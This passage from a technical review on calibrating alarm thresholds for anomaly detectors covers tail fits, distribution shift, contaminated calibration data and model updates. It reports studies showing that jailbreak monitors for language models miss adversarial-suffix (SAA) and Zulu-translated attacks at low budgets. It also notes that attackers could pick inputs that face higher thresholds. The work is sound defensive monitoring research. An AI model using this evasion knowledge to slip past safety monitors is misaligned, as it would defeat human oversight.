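| 0.0001% | 5.4 | 9.9 | 21.4 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where the sample still has about ten scores above the threshold, the choice of shape matters fairly little. At a rate of one in 100,000, the highest threshold is almost three times as far from the cut-off as the lowest. If the true shape is zero, an operator who uses the lowest threshold (4.7) gets about 19 false trips per 100,000 healthy units instead of one. An operator who uses the highest (13.6) gets one false trip per 39 million healthy units or so.

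The operator also has to estimate the scale. When the fitted shape is too high, the fitted scale tends to be too low, which offsets part of the error. An approximate 95% interval that accounts for uncertainty in both runs from 4.5 to 10.7, which is still far too wide to determine where the breaker should trip.

Besides sampling error, estimates can be wrong because the theorem describes a limit that real data may approach slowly. The σ = 1 detector from the earlier examples has normal healthy scores, for which the limiting shape is zero. Its correct threshold for an FPR of one in 100,000 is 4.26, where it catches 2.6% of anomalies. The top 2% of its healthy scores begin at 2.05 and exceed that cut-off by 0.37 on average. An exponential tail, which has shape zero, with this scale puts the threshold at 4.8. There the FPR is about a sixteenth of the target and the detector catches only 0.6%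 of anomalies, so the operator loses about three-quarters of the detections despite using the correct limiting shape.

### Tests on language models and detector scores

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It uses a small evaluation to predict how often a deployed model will do something harmful. For each query, it measures the probability p that the model gives a particular harmful output and converts p to a score, −log(−log p). It then takes the ten highest scores, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries above each one, and extends the line. Using a straight line amounts to fixing ξ at zero.

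They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics so they could check forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries against much larger sets. In one test, they forecast the share of queries that would exceed a level none of the evaluation queries had reached, which closely resembles setting a threshold beyond the largest healthy score. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about six or seven on average (0.76 to 0.84 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Forecasts from a log-normal distribution fitted to all the probabilities were wrong by a factor of roughly 2,000 to 11,000.

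This is good evidence that an operator who has to extrapolate should fit the tail and not the whole distribution, but the resulting estimate can still be far off. With the average error, a factor of six, a detector set for a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 could have an actual rate of six in 100,000, and some forecasts were worse. Averaging forecasts over many evaluation sets reduced the error to a factor of about 2.4, but an operator normally has just one calibration set. Jones and colleagues also say that their forecasts depend heavily on which queries are in the evaluation, lack uncertainty estimates, and do not account for a change in the kind of queries.

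*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of the worst query in a deployment set. The forecasts were made from 30% of 7,725 queries, and the other 70% were the deployment set. This is a much easier task, since the deployment set is only 2.3 times as large as the sample used to forecast it. The queries were also 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals, so a random split probably puts versions of the same request in both sets.

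For detector scores, *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) set generalised Pareto thresholds on normal training data and counted false alarms on held-out data, averaged over five splits:

| Dataset | Realised FPR, 1% target | Realised FPR, 0.1% target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KDD-http (web connections) | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| KDD-smtp (email connections) | 1.06% | 0.07% |
| Mammography | 1.08% | 0.16% |

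All three rates are close to the 1% target, but at the 0.1% target they range from 0.1 to 1.6 times the target. On the two datasets with the most variables, the false-alarm rate drifted above target. The paper attributes this to the model that produces the scores, which estimates densities poorly in many dimensions. Setting the threshold on training data probably made the drift worse, because a flexible model fits its own training data better than new data. Even the 0.1% target is 100 times a rate of one in 100,000.

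A tail fit can mislead even when it looks sound. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added noise to a language model's inputs and scored the toxicity of its replies. The fitted tail shape rose from 0.69 to 0.97, and a standard goodness-of-fit test showed no problem, but each fit used only 100 scores above the threshold. With 30,000 prompts, the difference in shape shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

The larger run revealed another fault, which came from using probabilities as toxicity scores. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, and many of the highest scores were close to that limit. The fitted shape parameters were 0.9 to 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails. After Zhou converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit, the shape parameters were between −0.18 and 0 and the fits passed on all four models. An operator who extrapolated from the raw scores could easily get a threshold above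 1, in which case the breaker would never trip.

### Whether to extrapolate at all

Some researchers extrapolate beyond the largest healthy score and report the uncertainty of their estimates. Others use only the ranks of the observed scores and set no finite threshold when there are too few scores. Siffer and colleagues object to ranks because the lowest false-positive rate obtainable from m healthy scores is 1/(m + 1), so a very low rate requires a huge sample. Gao used ranks with 23 healthy units and set the threshold to infinity, so no score could raise an alarm.

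*DANTE* (Cirfeta, 2026) used both approaches in one search for unusual noise in gravitational-wave detectors. For the main alarm, Cirfeta used the 99th percentile of 150,000 background scores, to avoid imposing a tail model on overlapping data. For a second threshold, the minimum similarity between signals at two detectors, Cirfeta fitted a generalised Pareto tail with a target of 0.1% and got 0.9750 (95% interval 0.9738 to 0.9759). The fitted shape was −0.48, which means the tail has a finite upper limit, leaving little room for error in the estimate. Cirfeta now treats the paper's results as historical because of a data-processing fault, but the contrast between the two thresholds still holds.

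*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) extrapolates much further. Its detector looks for hardware errors in matrix multiplications of 4,096 rows each, with a budget of one false alarm in a million multiplications. That requires a false-alarm rate of about 2.4 in ten billion per row. The paper fits a generalised Pareto tail because it is the standard model, "not because it fits these data". It also warns that the rate per row assumes independent rows, but dividing a budget by the number of checks is safe even if the rows are dependent. A greater concern is that the threshold lies between the highest scores of two sampling runs, so at least one score exceeded it. If that score came from a healthy row, the true rate is probably well above the stated one, because at the stated rate a healthy row should exceed the threshold only about once in four billion rows.

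Much of the disagreement is about whether the tail continues smoothly beyond the data. Suppose one healthy request in 20,000 comes from an unusual but legitimate source, such as an automated test that sends very long inputs, and scores far above all the others. There is a 61% chance that 10,000 calibration requests include none of these. A tail fitted to those requests could then appear to fit very well, but the breaker would trip at five times its budget or more. A certified threshold from 300,000 requests allows for such sources even if nobody has identified them.

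However, a breaker without a threshold never trips, so declining to set one leaves the system without that protection. If the operator is going to switch the breaker on anyway, a tail fit is a better guide to the threshold than a guess or a Gaussian formula.

The most direct check on the extrapolation is to count trips on fresh healthy data. If the true rate is 19 in 100,000, then 100,000 fresh scores should produce about 19 trips instead of one. With 10,000 fresh scores, there is still a 15% chance of seeing none. An operator with too little data for this can test the extrapolation on a smaller scale, for instance by fitting the tail to 1,000 scores, setting the threshold for a rate of one in 10,000, and counting trips among the other 9,000. Repeating this with different subsets shows how often the method misses by a factor of ten, although it cannot reveal a source of high scores too rare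 to appear in the sample.

The operator can also check whether moving the cut-off changes the result. Zhou requires at least 500 excesses and a shape parameter that changes by less than 0.05 when the cut-off moves by two percentage points. An unstable shape parameter is a good reason to reject a fit, but a stable one is weaker evidence for it because neighbouring cut-offs share most of their data.

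Collecting more healthy data is usually more useful than refining the tail model's fit. Estimating the tail's shape parameter to within 0.05 takes about 1,500 scores above the cut-off, or 77,000 healthy scores if the cut-off is set at the top 2%. That is a quarter of the 300,000 needed to certify a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 without any tail model. However, an operator running 500 long tasks a month would need 50 years to collect 300,000 scores. Such an operator can only extrapolate to a rate of one in 100,000, and may do better to choose a higher permitted rate that the data can support.

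## When healthy data do not match the traffic

Every guarantee for a threshold set from healthy data assumes that the healthy units in the calibration set and those in later traffic come from the same distribution. If they don't, the threshold has the intended FPR only on data like the calibration set. Adding more calibration data from the same source doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

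Suppose healthy calibration scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and healthy scores in real traffic have the same spread but a higher mean.

| Budget | Threshold | FPR if the mean is 0.5 higher | FPR if the mean is 1 higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1.64 | 13% | 26% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.48% | 1.8% |

A shift of one standard deviation multiplies false trips by five at a 5% budget and by 18 at a 0.1% budget. The margin in a certified threshold is too small to offset such a shift. With 1,000 calibration units and a 1% budget, the margin lowers the average FPR to 0.5%, but a shift of half a standard deviation raises it to about 1.9%.

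An unrepresentative calibration set misplaces the threshold but does not change the scores, so the AUROC stays the same and moving the threshold restores the intended FPR. An unrepresentative reference set changes the scores, and some anomalies may then score below healthy units, in which case no threshold can separate them.

### Thresholds from curated prompts

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studies both problems in four jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples, GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect reads hidden states linked to refusal, and the fourth is a supervised linear probe. The paper tests each detector on four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve attack families, including adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewording and translation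 into Zulu.

Each detector's threshold was first set for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated instruction dataset. MTK's FPR on other Dolly prompts was close to 5%, at least on Llama-2. On ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts, its FPR ranged from 11.6% to 27.2% across the four models, compared with 12.4% to 19.8% for the linear probe and 7.8% to 30.4% for GradSafe. HiddenDetect also exceeded 5% on three of the four models, but by smaller margins. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce an FPR of up to about 9%, but most detector-model pairs exceeded that.

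MTK's FPR was lower when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the size of the calibration set doesn't explain the excess. The reference sets of MTK and the probe also contained Dolly prompts, which may explain part of it. Healthy prompts that resemble the reference set get low scores, so calibrating on them gives a low threshold. But the study's baseline, which measures only how improbable a prompt's text is, has no reference set, and its FPR on ToxicChat was still 12% to 17%.

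An operator who tested these thresholds on more Dolly prompts would have found nothing wrong. Holding back part of a collection for testing protects against overfitting to particular prompts, but the test prompts still come from the same source.

Tehabsim and colleagues then set the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. MTK's FPR on fresh ToxicChat prompts fell to 3.2–5.4%, but detection fell too. The table gives the average TPR over the twelve families for two of the detectors.

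| Detector and model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95% | 71% |
| Probe, Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88% | 68% |
| Probe, Mistral | 16.6% | 77% | 51% |
| Probe, Vicuna | 16.4% | 77% | 40% |
| GradSafe, Llama-2 | 7.8% | 78% | 70% |
| GradSafe, Llama-3 | 11.0% | 86% | 65% |
| GradSafe, Mistral | 30.4% | 75% | 35% |
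| GradSafe, Vicuna | 26.0% | 74% | 41% |

On Mistral, GradSafe tripped on 30% of healthy prompts, and resetting its threshold to lower that rate eliminated more than half of its detections. A detection rate measured with a threshold set on curated data can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector will work on real traffic.

### Attack families missed at a 1% budget

At a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average across the families. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17%. Some detectors also missed every attack in a family, which the averages do not show. The clearest case is SAA, which puts the harmful request in a fixed template and adds an adversarial suffix.

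| Detector and model | AUROC on SAA | TPR at 1% budget | TPR at 5% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK, Mistral | 0.981 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Probe, Mistral | 0.968 | 0% | 47% |
| GradSafe, Llama-2 | 0.957 | 0% | 81% |
| MTK, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 0% | 11% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0% | 0.2% |

SAA prompts are so alike that their scores probably fall in a narrow band, as in the σ = 0.5 example. A small change in the threshold can then determine whether the detector catches nearly all of them or almost none. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of SAA prompts at a realised FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. With 500 healthy test prompts, the 95% interval around 5.4% extends to about 7.8%, so the two settings are hard to tell apart by their measured FPRs.

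The original SAA prompts all contain the same request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 more with different requests. At the 5% budget, MTK caught 0.7% of these on Llama-3, but 97% when they removed the suffix, so the suffix evidently prevented detection. Even with SAA excluded, nine of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20% at the 5% budget. Prompts translated into Zulu were such a family in eight of the nine.

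The baseline that measures text improbability caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at the 1% budget, although its average AUROC was below 0.6 on all four. It would be a useful addition to an internal detector.

The tests used published attacks that nobody had adapted to the detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better. The models are also old and small, and some of the detectors were adaptations of the original code, so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems.

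### Changing the reference set

MTK's reference set contains 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer of the model, MTK ranks all 1,600 by their closeness to the new prompt and takes the average rank of the k nearest benign ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ, summed over j from 1 to k

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious examples closer to the new prompt than the j-th nearest benign one. If k is 3 and these numbers are 0, 1 and 2, r is 2 + 1 = 3. MTK then scores how unusual the sequence of r values across the layers is, so every score depends on which examples are in the reference set.

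To measure this dependence, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with either ordinary malicious prompts or SAA-style prompts. They reset the threshold to a 5% budget each time and averaged the results over three versions of the reference set.

| Model | SAA caught, ordinary replacements | SAA caught, SAA-style replacements | Other families caught, ordinary | Other families caught, SAA-style |
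| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 0% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 36% | 32% | 42% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

Adding examples of the missed attack fixed the problem on two models and mostly fixed it on a third. On Mistral, it slightly lowered SAA detection and cut detection of the other attack families by three-quarters. A developer who patches a detector this way has to retest it on every other family.

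Chance differences between reference sets can matter as much. When the researchers redrew only MTK's reference set and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral varied from 0% to 100%. On every model, the random seeds in MTK's released configuration ranked first or second in average AUROC among about 50 seeds, so results from the released version alone overstate what another draw would usually achieve.

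### Two encoders and one quantile rule

Machine monitoring has the same problem without any attackers. Sánchez Andreu (2026), in *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems*, re-examined his own earlier work on bearings that ran until they wore out. A neural network, the encoder, turned each short window of vibration into a vector. The score was the vector's Mahalanobis distance from windows recorded early in the bearing's life, and the threshold was the 99.9% quantile of those early scores. About 0.1% of the early windows exceeded it with either encoder. On other healthy records from the same runs, the FPR was very different:

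| Run | FPR, encoder A | FPR, encoder B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Second | 0.50% | 2.1% |
| Fourth | 0.05% | 3.5% |

Encoder B was trained on ordinary photographs. Encoder A was meant to use weights trained on gravitational-wave data, but the audit found that those weights had probably never loaded. Sánchez Andreu withdrew his claims about what that training contributed.

The rates are probably high partly because the threshold came from the reference set itself, whose windows tend to score lower than new ones. The bearings may also have changed between the early records and the later healthy ones. The audit can't separate these causes. The individual rates are also uncertain because there were only three runs and the windows overlap.

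The unequal false-positive rates distorted the original comparison of the encoders. On the fourth run, 3,438 worn-bearing windows and four healthy ones exceeded the threshold with encoder A, a ratio of 859.5. Encoder B's ratio was 1.97. When Sánchez Andreu set both encoders to an observed FPR of about 0.09%, A detected 49% of the worn windows and B detected 0.5%. Encoder A was still much better on this run, but Sánchez Andreu matched the rates using the test data, so no operator could have set those thresholds in advance.

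In a second set of bearings, an unsuitable reference set caused many early false alarms. When the reference data came from each bearing's own early running, none of nine bearings had an early false alarm. When it came from outside the bearing's own series, the average early FPR was 69%.

### False trips after a cleared fault

In an electrical grid, the mismatch can arise within one second. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*, tested detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line. Each one-second simulation included healthy operation before the fault and after it was cleared. The detectors scored overlapping 20-millisecond windows, with a false-positive limit of 0.1% across all healthy windows combined.

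All four detectors met the budget on average, but nearly all the false trips came after the fault had cleared:

| Detector | FPR, all healthy windows | FPR, well before the fault | FPR, after clearing | Simulations with a false trip after clearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees | 0.079% | 0.006% | 0.138% | 11.3% |
| Neural network | 0.078% | 0.023% | 0.122% | 12.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.092% | 0.002% | 0.164% | 16.8% |
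| Current-imbalance rule | 0.089% | 0% | 0.161% | 19.1% |

Oelhaf and colleagues suggest that electrical disturbances left over from the fault cause these trips. A false trip could disconnect healthy equipment while the grid is still recovering, so it may do more harm then than during normal operation.

The overall rate looks acceptable partly because of the mix of windows. The figures imply that about 55% of the healthy windows came after a fault was cleared. Faults are rare in a real grid, so such windows would be a tiny share of a year's recordings. An operator who set a 0.1% threshold on those recordings would get a lower threshold than the study's, and therefore an even higher FPR after faults.

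When the overall budget was tightened to 0.01%, the boosted trees tripped falsely after clearing in 1.6% of simulations, down from 11.3%. Their miss rate on windows with a fully developed fault rose from 0.007% to 0.2%, which may be a good trade. Logistic regression's miss rate rose from 2% to 16%. The data contain no healthy disturbances, such as switching or energising a transformer, so the rates under those conditions are unknown.

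### Why an overall budget does not protect each group

The overall FPR is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by their shares w of healthy traffic:

FPR = Σ w_g × FPR_g

A group that makes up a share w of healthy requests can have an FPR as high as α/w without pushing the overall FPR above α. If 2% of healthy requests are in Welsh, a breaker with a 1% budget could stop half of them. If the Welsh share then rose to 10%, the overall FPR would be at least 5%, even if the breaker treated each request exactly as before. An unfamiliar mix of tasks may also be why Gao's monitors missed their 10% budget on AgentDojo.

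*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) gives a measured example from a system that suppresses alarms in intensive care. Its guarantee limits a different error rate from the FPR, but the arithmetic is the same. The system stayed within its 5% limit overall, but the error rate was 7.5% (16 of 213) for alarms without a usable pulse signal, which made up about 6% of the total, and 2.9% (180 of 6,133) for the rest. These counts include the same events more than once, so they are weaker evidence than their size suggests, but the error rate for alarms without a usable pulse signal also exceeded the limit in two of three separate runs.

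Separate thresholds can enforce a budget for each group if every group has enough healthy data. An operator who wants 95% confidence that all the groups are within budget at once can divide the 5% error probability by the number of groups. The smallest usable calibration set for each is then:

| Number of groups | Healthy units per group, 1% budget | Healthy units per group, 0.1% budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
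| 1 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 5 | 459 | 4,603 |
| 10 | 528 | 5,296 |
| 20 | 597 | 5,989 |

The number of healthy units needed from each group rises only slowly as groups are added. The main difficulty is collecting enough from rare groups. To get 528 healthy units from a group that makes up 2% of traffic, an operator sampling at random has to collect about 26,400.

Research datasets are often smaller than this, even when they aren't divided into groups. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) set thresholds for 1% and 5% FPRs on a calibration set with 51 safe examples. Each example is about 2% of that set, so the observed FPR can be 0% or 2%, but not 1%. Even setting the threshold at the highest of the 51 scores gives only 40% confidence that the true FPR is at most 1%.

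### Unnoticed anomalies in the healthy data

Calibration data from real traffic may include attacks or faults that nobody has noticed. These usually score high, which pushes the threshold up, so the breaker trips less often and misses more. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give a limit on the resulting FPR for the conformal rule:

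FPR ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − F₁)

The calibration set has n₀ healthy units and n₁ anomalies, and F₁ is the expected share of the anomalies that score no higher than the threshold. Suppose five of 1,000 calibration units are anomalies that score above every healthy unit. At a 1% budget, the limit on the average FPR falls to 0.5%, and the σ = 1 detector would catch about 40% of anomalies instead of 50%. With ten such anomalies, the threshold equals the score of one of them, so the breaker trips only on units that score at least that high.

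If the hidden anomalies score low, they lower the threshold slightly. Five anomalies below the threshold raise the limit on the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.005%. Contamination at this level can therefore reduce detection much more than it can increase false positives.

Removing the highest scores without checking them is a poor solution because some belong to healthy units. Bashari and colleagues compared this with reviewing the 50 highest-scoring units and removing only the confirmed anomalies. The table gives averages over six image datasets at a 1% budget.

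| Anomalies in the calibration set | FPR, no cleaning | FPR, top scores removed unchecked | FPR, top 50 reviewed | Detections after review (no cleaning = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 117 |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 152 |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 179 |

Removing units without checking them broke the false-positive budget in every case, even though the experimenters removed exactly as many units as there were anomalies. Reviewing 50 of the right units recovered most of the lost detections. Calibrating on only 50 randomly chosen, reviewed units detected nothing, because 50 units are too few to support a 1% budget.

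Review catches anomalies only if they score high enough for someone to look at them. If a model misbehaved in the same way throughout the recording period, that behaviour would be in the reference set, and the detector could score it as normal. An attacker who can add to the healthy data might cause this deliberately, but Bashari and colleagues exclude that case.

### Real traffic, separate thresholds or weights

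Calibrating on recent real traffic is usually the best starting point, but it assumes that traffic in the following weeks will resemble the sample, and samples of real traffic can differ considerably. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. At the same thresholds, they flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat, another collection of real conversations. The calibration sample was large, so chance can't explain the difference. Language may be one reason, since 46% of the WildChat sample was in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS sample, but other differences may matter too.

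The monitors missed more harmful requests with the stricter LMSYS thresholds. Karne tested them on 344 harmful requests that a model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. WildGuard, a classifier that reads the text, missed 177 of them with the WildChat threshold and 258 with the LMSYS one. Qwen3Guard, another text classifier, missed 245 and 330. An operator who tries to be safe by calibrating on the most difficult traffic available may therefore lose most of the detections.

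Separate thresholds suit conditions that the operator can identify when the score arrives. They assume that healthy traffic within each condition stays the same, though the mix of conditions can change. A relay could briefly use a higher threshold after clearing a fault, if it can detect when the fault has cleared. Conditions that users control are riskier because an attacker can choose the one with a higher threshold, for example by writing requests in a particular language.

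Weighted conformal methods adjust old calibration data to a new mix of traffic. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration unit a weight equal to how much more common inputs like it are in the new traffic than in the old. The weighted p-value of a new unit with score s and weight w is

p(s) = (w + sum of the weights of calibration units scoring at or above s) / (w + sum of all calibration weights)

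As before, the breaker trips when p(s) is at most α. The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs may change but the distribution of scores for a given kind of input does not. A change in the monitored model would break this assumption.

In a test on aerofoil noise measurements, Tibshirani and colleagues built prediction intervals meant to contain 90% of new values. The intervals contained 90.2% when the new data came from the same source and 82.2% after an artificial shift. Weighting raised the shifted figure to 90.8%, but they had created the shift themselves and so knew the exact weights.

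An operator has to estimate the weights. In *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) train a classifier to distinguish calibration units from current ones and convert its probabilities into weights. If current traffic includes a wave of attacks, the classifier will treat the attacks as part of the shift and may give large weights to the calibration units most like them. The method also fails, as Hennhöfer and colleagues state, for kinds of input that the calibration data could never have contained, because no weight can make up for missing examples.

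Even a few examples may not be enough. Suppose 980 of 1,000 calibration requests are short and 20 are long, but half of current healthy traffic is long. Each short request gets a weight of 0.5/0.98, or 0.51, and each long one 0.5/0.02, or 25. The effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 78

so the 1,000 requests are worth about 78. A new long request that scores above the whole calibration set has a p-value of 25/1,025, or 2.4%. With a 1% budget, the breaker can't trip on any long request, however extreme.

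A random adjustment can bring the p-value below that floor. In this example, the p-value would be spread evenly between 0 and 2.4%, so the breaker would trip on the most extreme long request only about 41% of the time. Hennhöfer and Preisach prefer to fit a smooth curve to the weighted scores, which gives a repeatable answer. But their method has no guarantee for a finite sample, and its results beyond the highest scores depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

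Estimating the weights requires a sample of current traffic. If that sample is large and almost entirely healthy, the operator can calibrate on it directly and avoid the extra assumptions that weighting requires. Weighting is more useful when experts have checked the old data at great expense but the new data are unchecked, as long as the old data contain plenty of examples of everything now common.

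## When the monitored model changes under a fixed threshold

A threshold can also go wrong when the traffic stays the same, because developers keep updating the monitored model. Further training changes the model's activations even for identical prompts, which affects any detector that reads those activations. If nobody adjusts the detector, it applies its old weights and threshold to the updated model's activations.

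For a linear probe with direction w, the effect is easy to calculate. If an update moves the average healthy activation by a vector d, the average healthy score moves by

w · d = |w| × |d| × cos θ

where |w| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. With thousands of entries θ is usually close to 90°, so most of the movement has no effect on the score. But d can be so long that a small part of it matters. In one experiment by Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, 25 steps of fine-tuning Mistral 7B on a safety dataset moved the entries of the average healthy activation by about 0.8 standard deviations each. The length of d was 51 and the cosine 0.04, which puts about 2 units of the movement along the probe's direction. Fine-tuning on general instructions gave a length of 29 but a cosine near zero,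 and the scores barely moved.

A pure anomaly detector is probably more exposed than a probe, because a Mahalanobis distance grows when activations shift in any direction. If the 4,096 entries were independent and normal, healthy squared distances would average 4,096 with a standard deviation of 91. A shift of length 29 would add about 830, and nearly every healthy prompt would trip the detector. This is only an illustration, because real activations are correlated. Shire and Kim tested only probes.

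### Equal shifts and weaker signals

If an update adds the same amount to every score, each anomalous prompt still scores above the same healthy prompts as before, so the AUROC cannot change. The threshold stays where it was, so both the FPR and the TPR do change. For the σ = 1 detector with a threshold set for a 1% FPR:

| Shift of all scores, in standard deviations | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
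| −1 | 0.04% | 16% | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.24% | 31% | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 0.95 |
| +0.5 | 3.4% | 69% | 0.95 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 84% | 0.95 |

Stretching all the scores around a common point also changes how many healthy scores lie above the threshold, but it leaves the AUROC the same because the scores stay in the same order.

An update can also weaken the detector's signal. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes a simple geometric case. If the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts turns by an angle θ, the distance between the two groups' average scores on the old probe shrinks by a factor of cos θ, while their spread stays the same. A 60° turn would halve the distance. For the σ = 1 detector, that would lower the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.79 and the TPR at a 1% FPR from 50% to 12%, and changing the threshold could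 not recover the loss. According to Shire and Kim, Tsatsos found that the measured angle poorly predicted whether a probe still worked on real models.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) uses artificial scores to compare two kinds of damage: a shift in the scores and a weaker signal. Shifting all scores equally left the AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal. The old threshold can therefore fail even when the AUROC is unchanged, and a drop in AUROC doesn't show whether a new threshold would help. To distinguish a shift from a weaker signal, Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same prompts.

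### Sixteen updates of public models

Shire and Kim measured how far real updates move the FPR. They trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts, set a plug-in threshold for a 1% FPR, and then replaced the model without changing the probe or the threshold. They tested 16 updates between public models of up to nine billion parameters and repeated two of the updates on a second dataset, giving 18 test cells. Each result is an average over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the healthy prompts into calibration and test data.

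A cell counted as damaged if the false-positive rate at least doubled, which makes the detector too strict, or fell to half or less, which makes it too permissive.

| Phase | Updates | Cells | Too strict | Too permissive | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Six from a base model to its instruction-following version, one from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Four new versions of instruction-following models, five single stages of post-training | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

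The largest rise in FPR came from updating Mistral 7B from its base version to its instruction-following version. On one dataset, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. No AUROC in the other 17 cells changed by more. The table shows this cell and five others. The ratios in the table are averages over the random splits, so the first ratio differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01.

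| Update | FPR after, as a multiple of FPR before | TPR before and after | AUROC before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-following | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.9170, 0.9112 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-following | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.9199, 0.9213 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first stage of post-training | 5.9 | 71.0%, 89.8% | 0.9730, 0.9760 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.9163, 0.9161 |
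| OLMo 2 7B, second stage of post-training | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.9860, 0.9864 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.9776, 0.9733 |

In all ten cells where the detector became too strict, it also caught more harmful prompts, as it would if the threshold were lowered. The last row is the dangerous case for a circuit breaker, because the detector lost half of its detections. It also produced almost no false trips, so user complaints would not have revealed the loss.

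False trips rose even more on prompts that sound dangerous but are safe. At a nearby layer of the first Mistral update, the probe flagged 48.0% of 250 such prompts, up from 5.3%.

These counts are not estimates of how often updates break a detector. Shire and Kim chose the Phase 1 updates without a written rule, and in that phase they fed raw prompts to instruction-following models, which normally receive them inside a chat template. Phase 2 used the templates, so the difference between the phases may come from the input format as much as from the kind of update. The direction of the change also depended on where the probe read the model. When Shire and Kim read only the last position of the prompt in Phase 2 instead of averaging over the user's message, no cell was too strict and three were too permissive.

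Hardware doesn't explain the changes, since the same Mistral weights gave FPRs within 0.3% of each other on two types of processor. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network gave similar results, with the FPR at least doubling in seven of the nine Phase 1 cells. A looser budget reduced the number of damaged cells, but with a 5% threshold, five of the 18 cells were still too strict and one was too permissive.

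The counts for the linear probes are all descriptive, because Shire and Kim wrote their classification of the 18 cells after every score existed and chose the limits of double and half after seeing the first Phase 1 scores. They did register the rule for choosing the Phase 2 updates, and several predictions, before they had any Phase 2 evaluation scores. Before scoring the neural network, they also registered a prediction that its FPR would at least double in six or more of the nine Phase 1 cells, which held. These registrations were dated entries in their own private repository, which are weaker evidence than entries in a public registry. They report every entry. Of 107 predictions, 69 held, 32 did not, and six had no clear outcome or were never tested.

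### Predicting the change from the mean and spread

Most of the change in FPR came from two properties of the healthy scores, their mean and their standard deviation. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Shire and Kim's model gives each old healthy score x a new value

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the new values reach the old threshold. This assumes that the update moves and stretches the distribution but keeps its shape. Suppose healthy scores start with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold is 2.33, and an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2. If the scores are normal, the FPR rises from 1% to 6.4%. The higher mean alone would raise it only to 3.4%.

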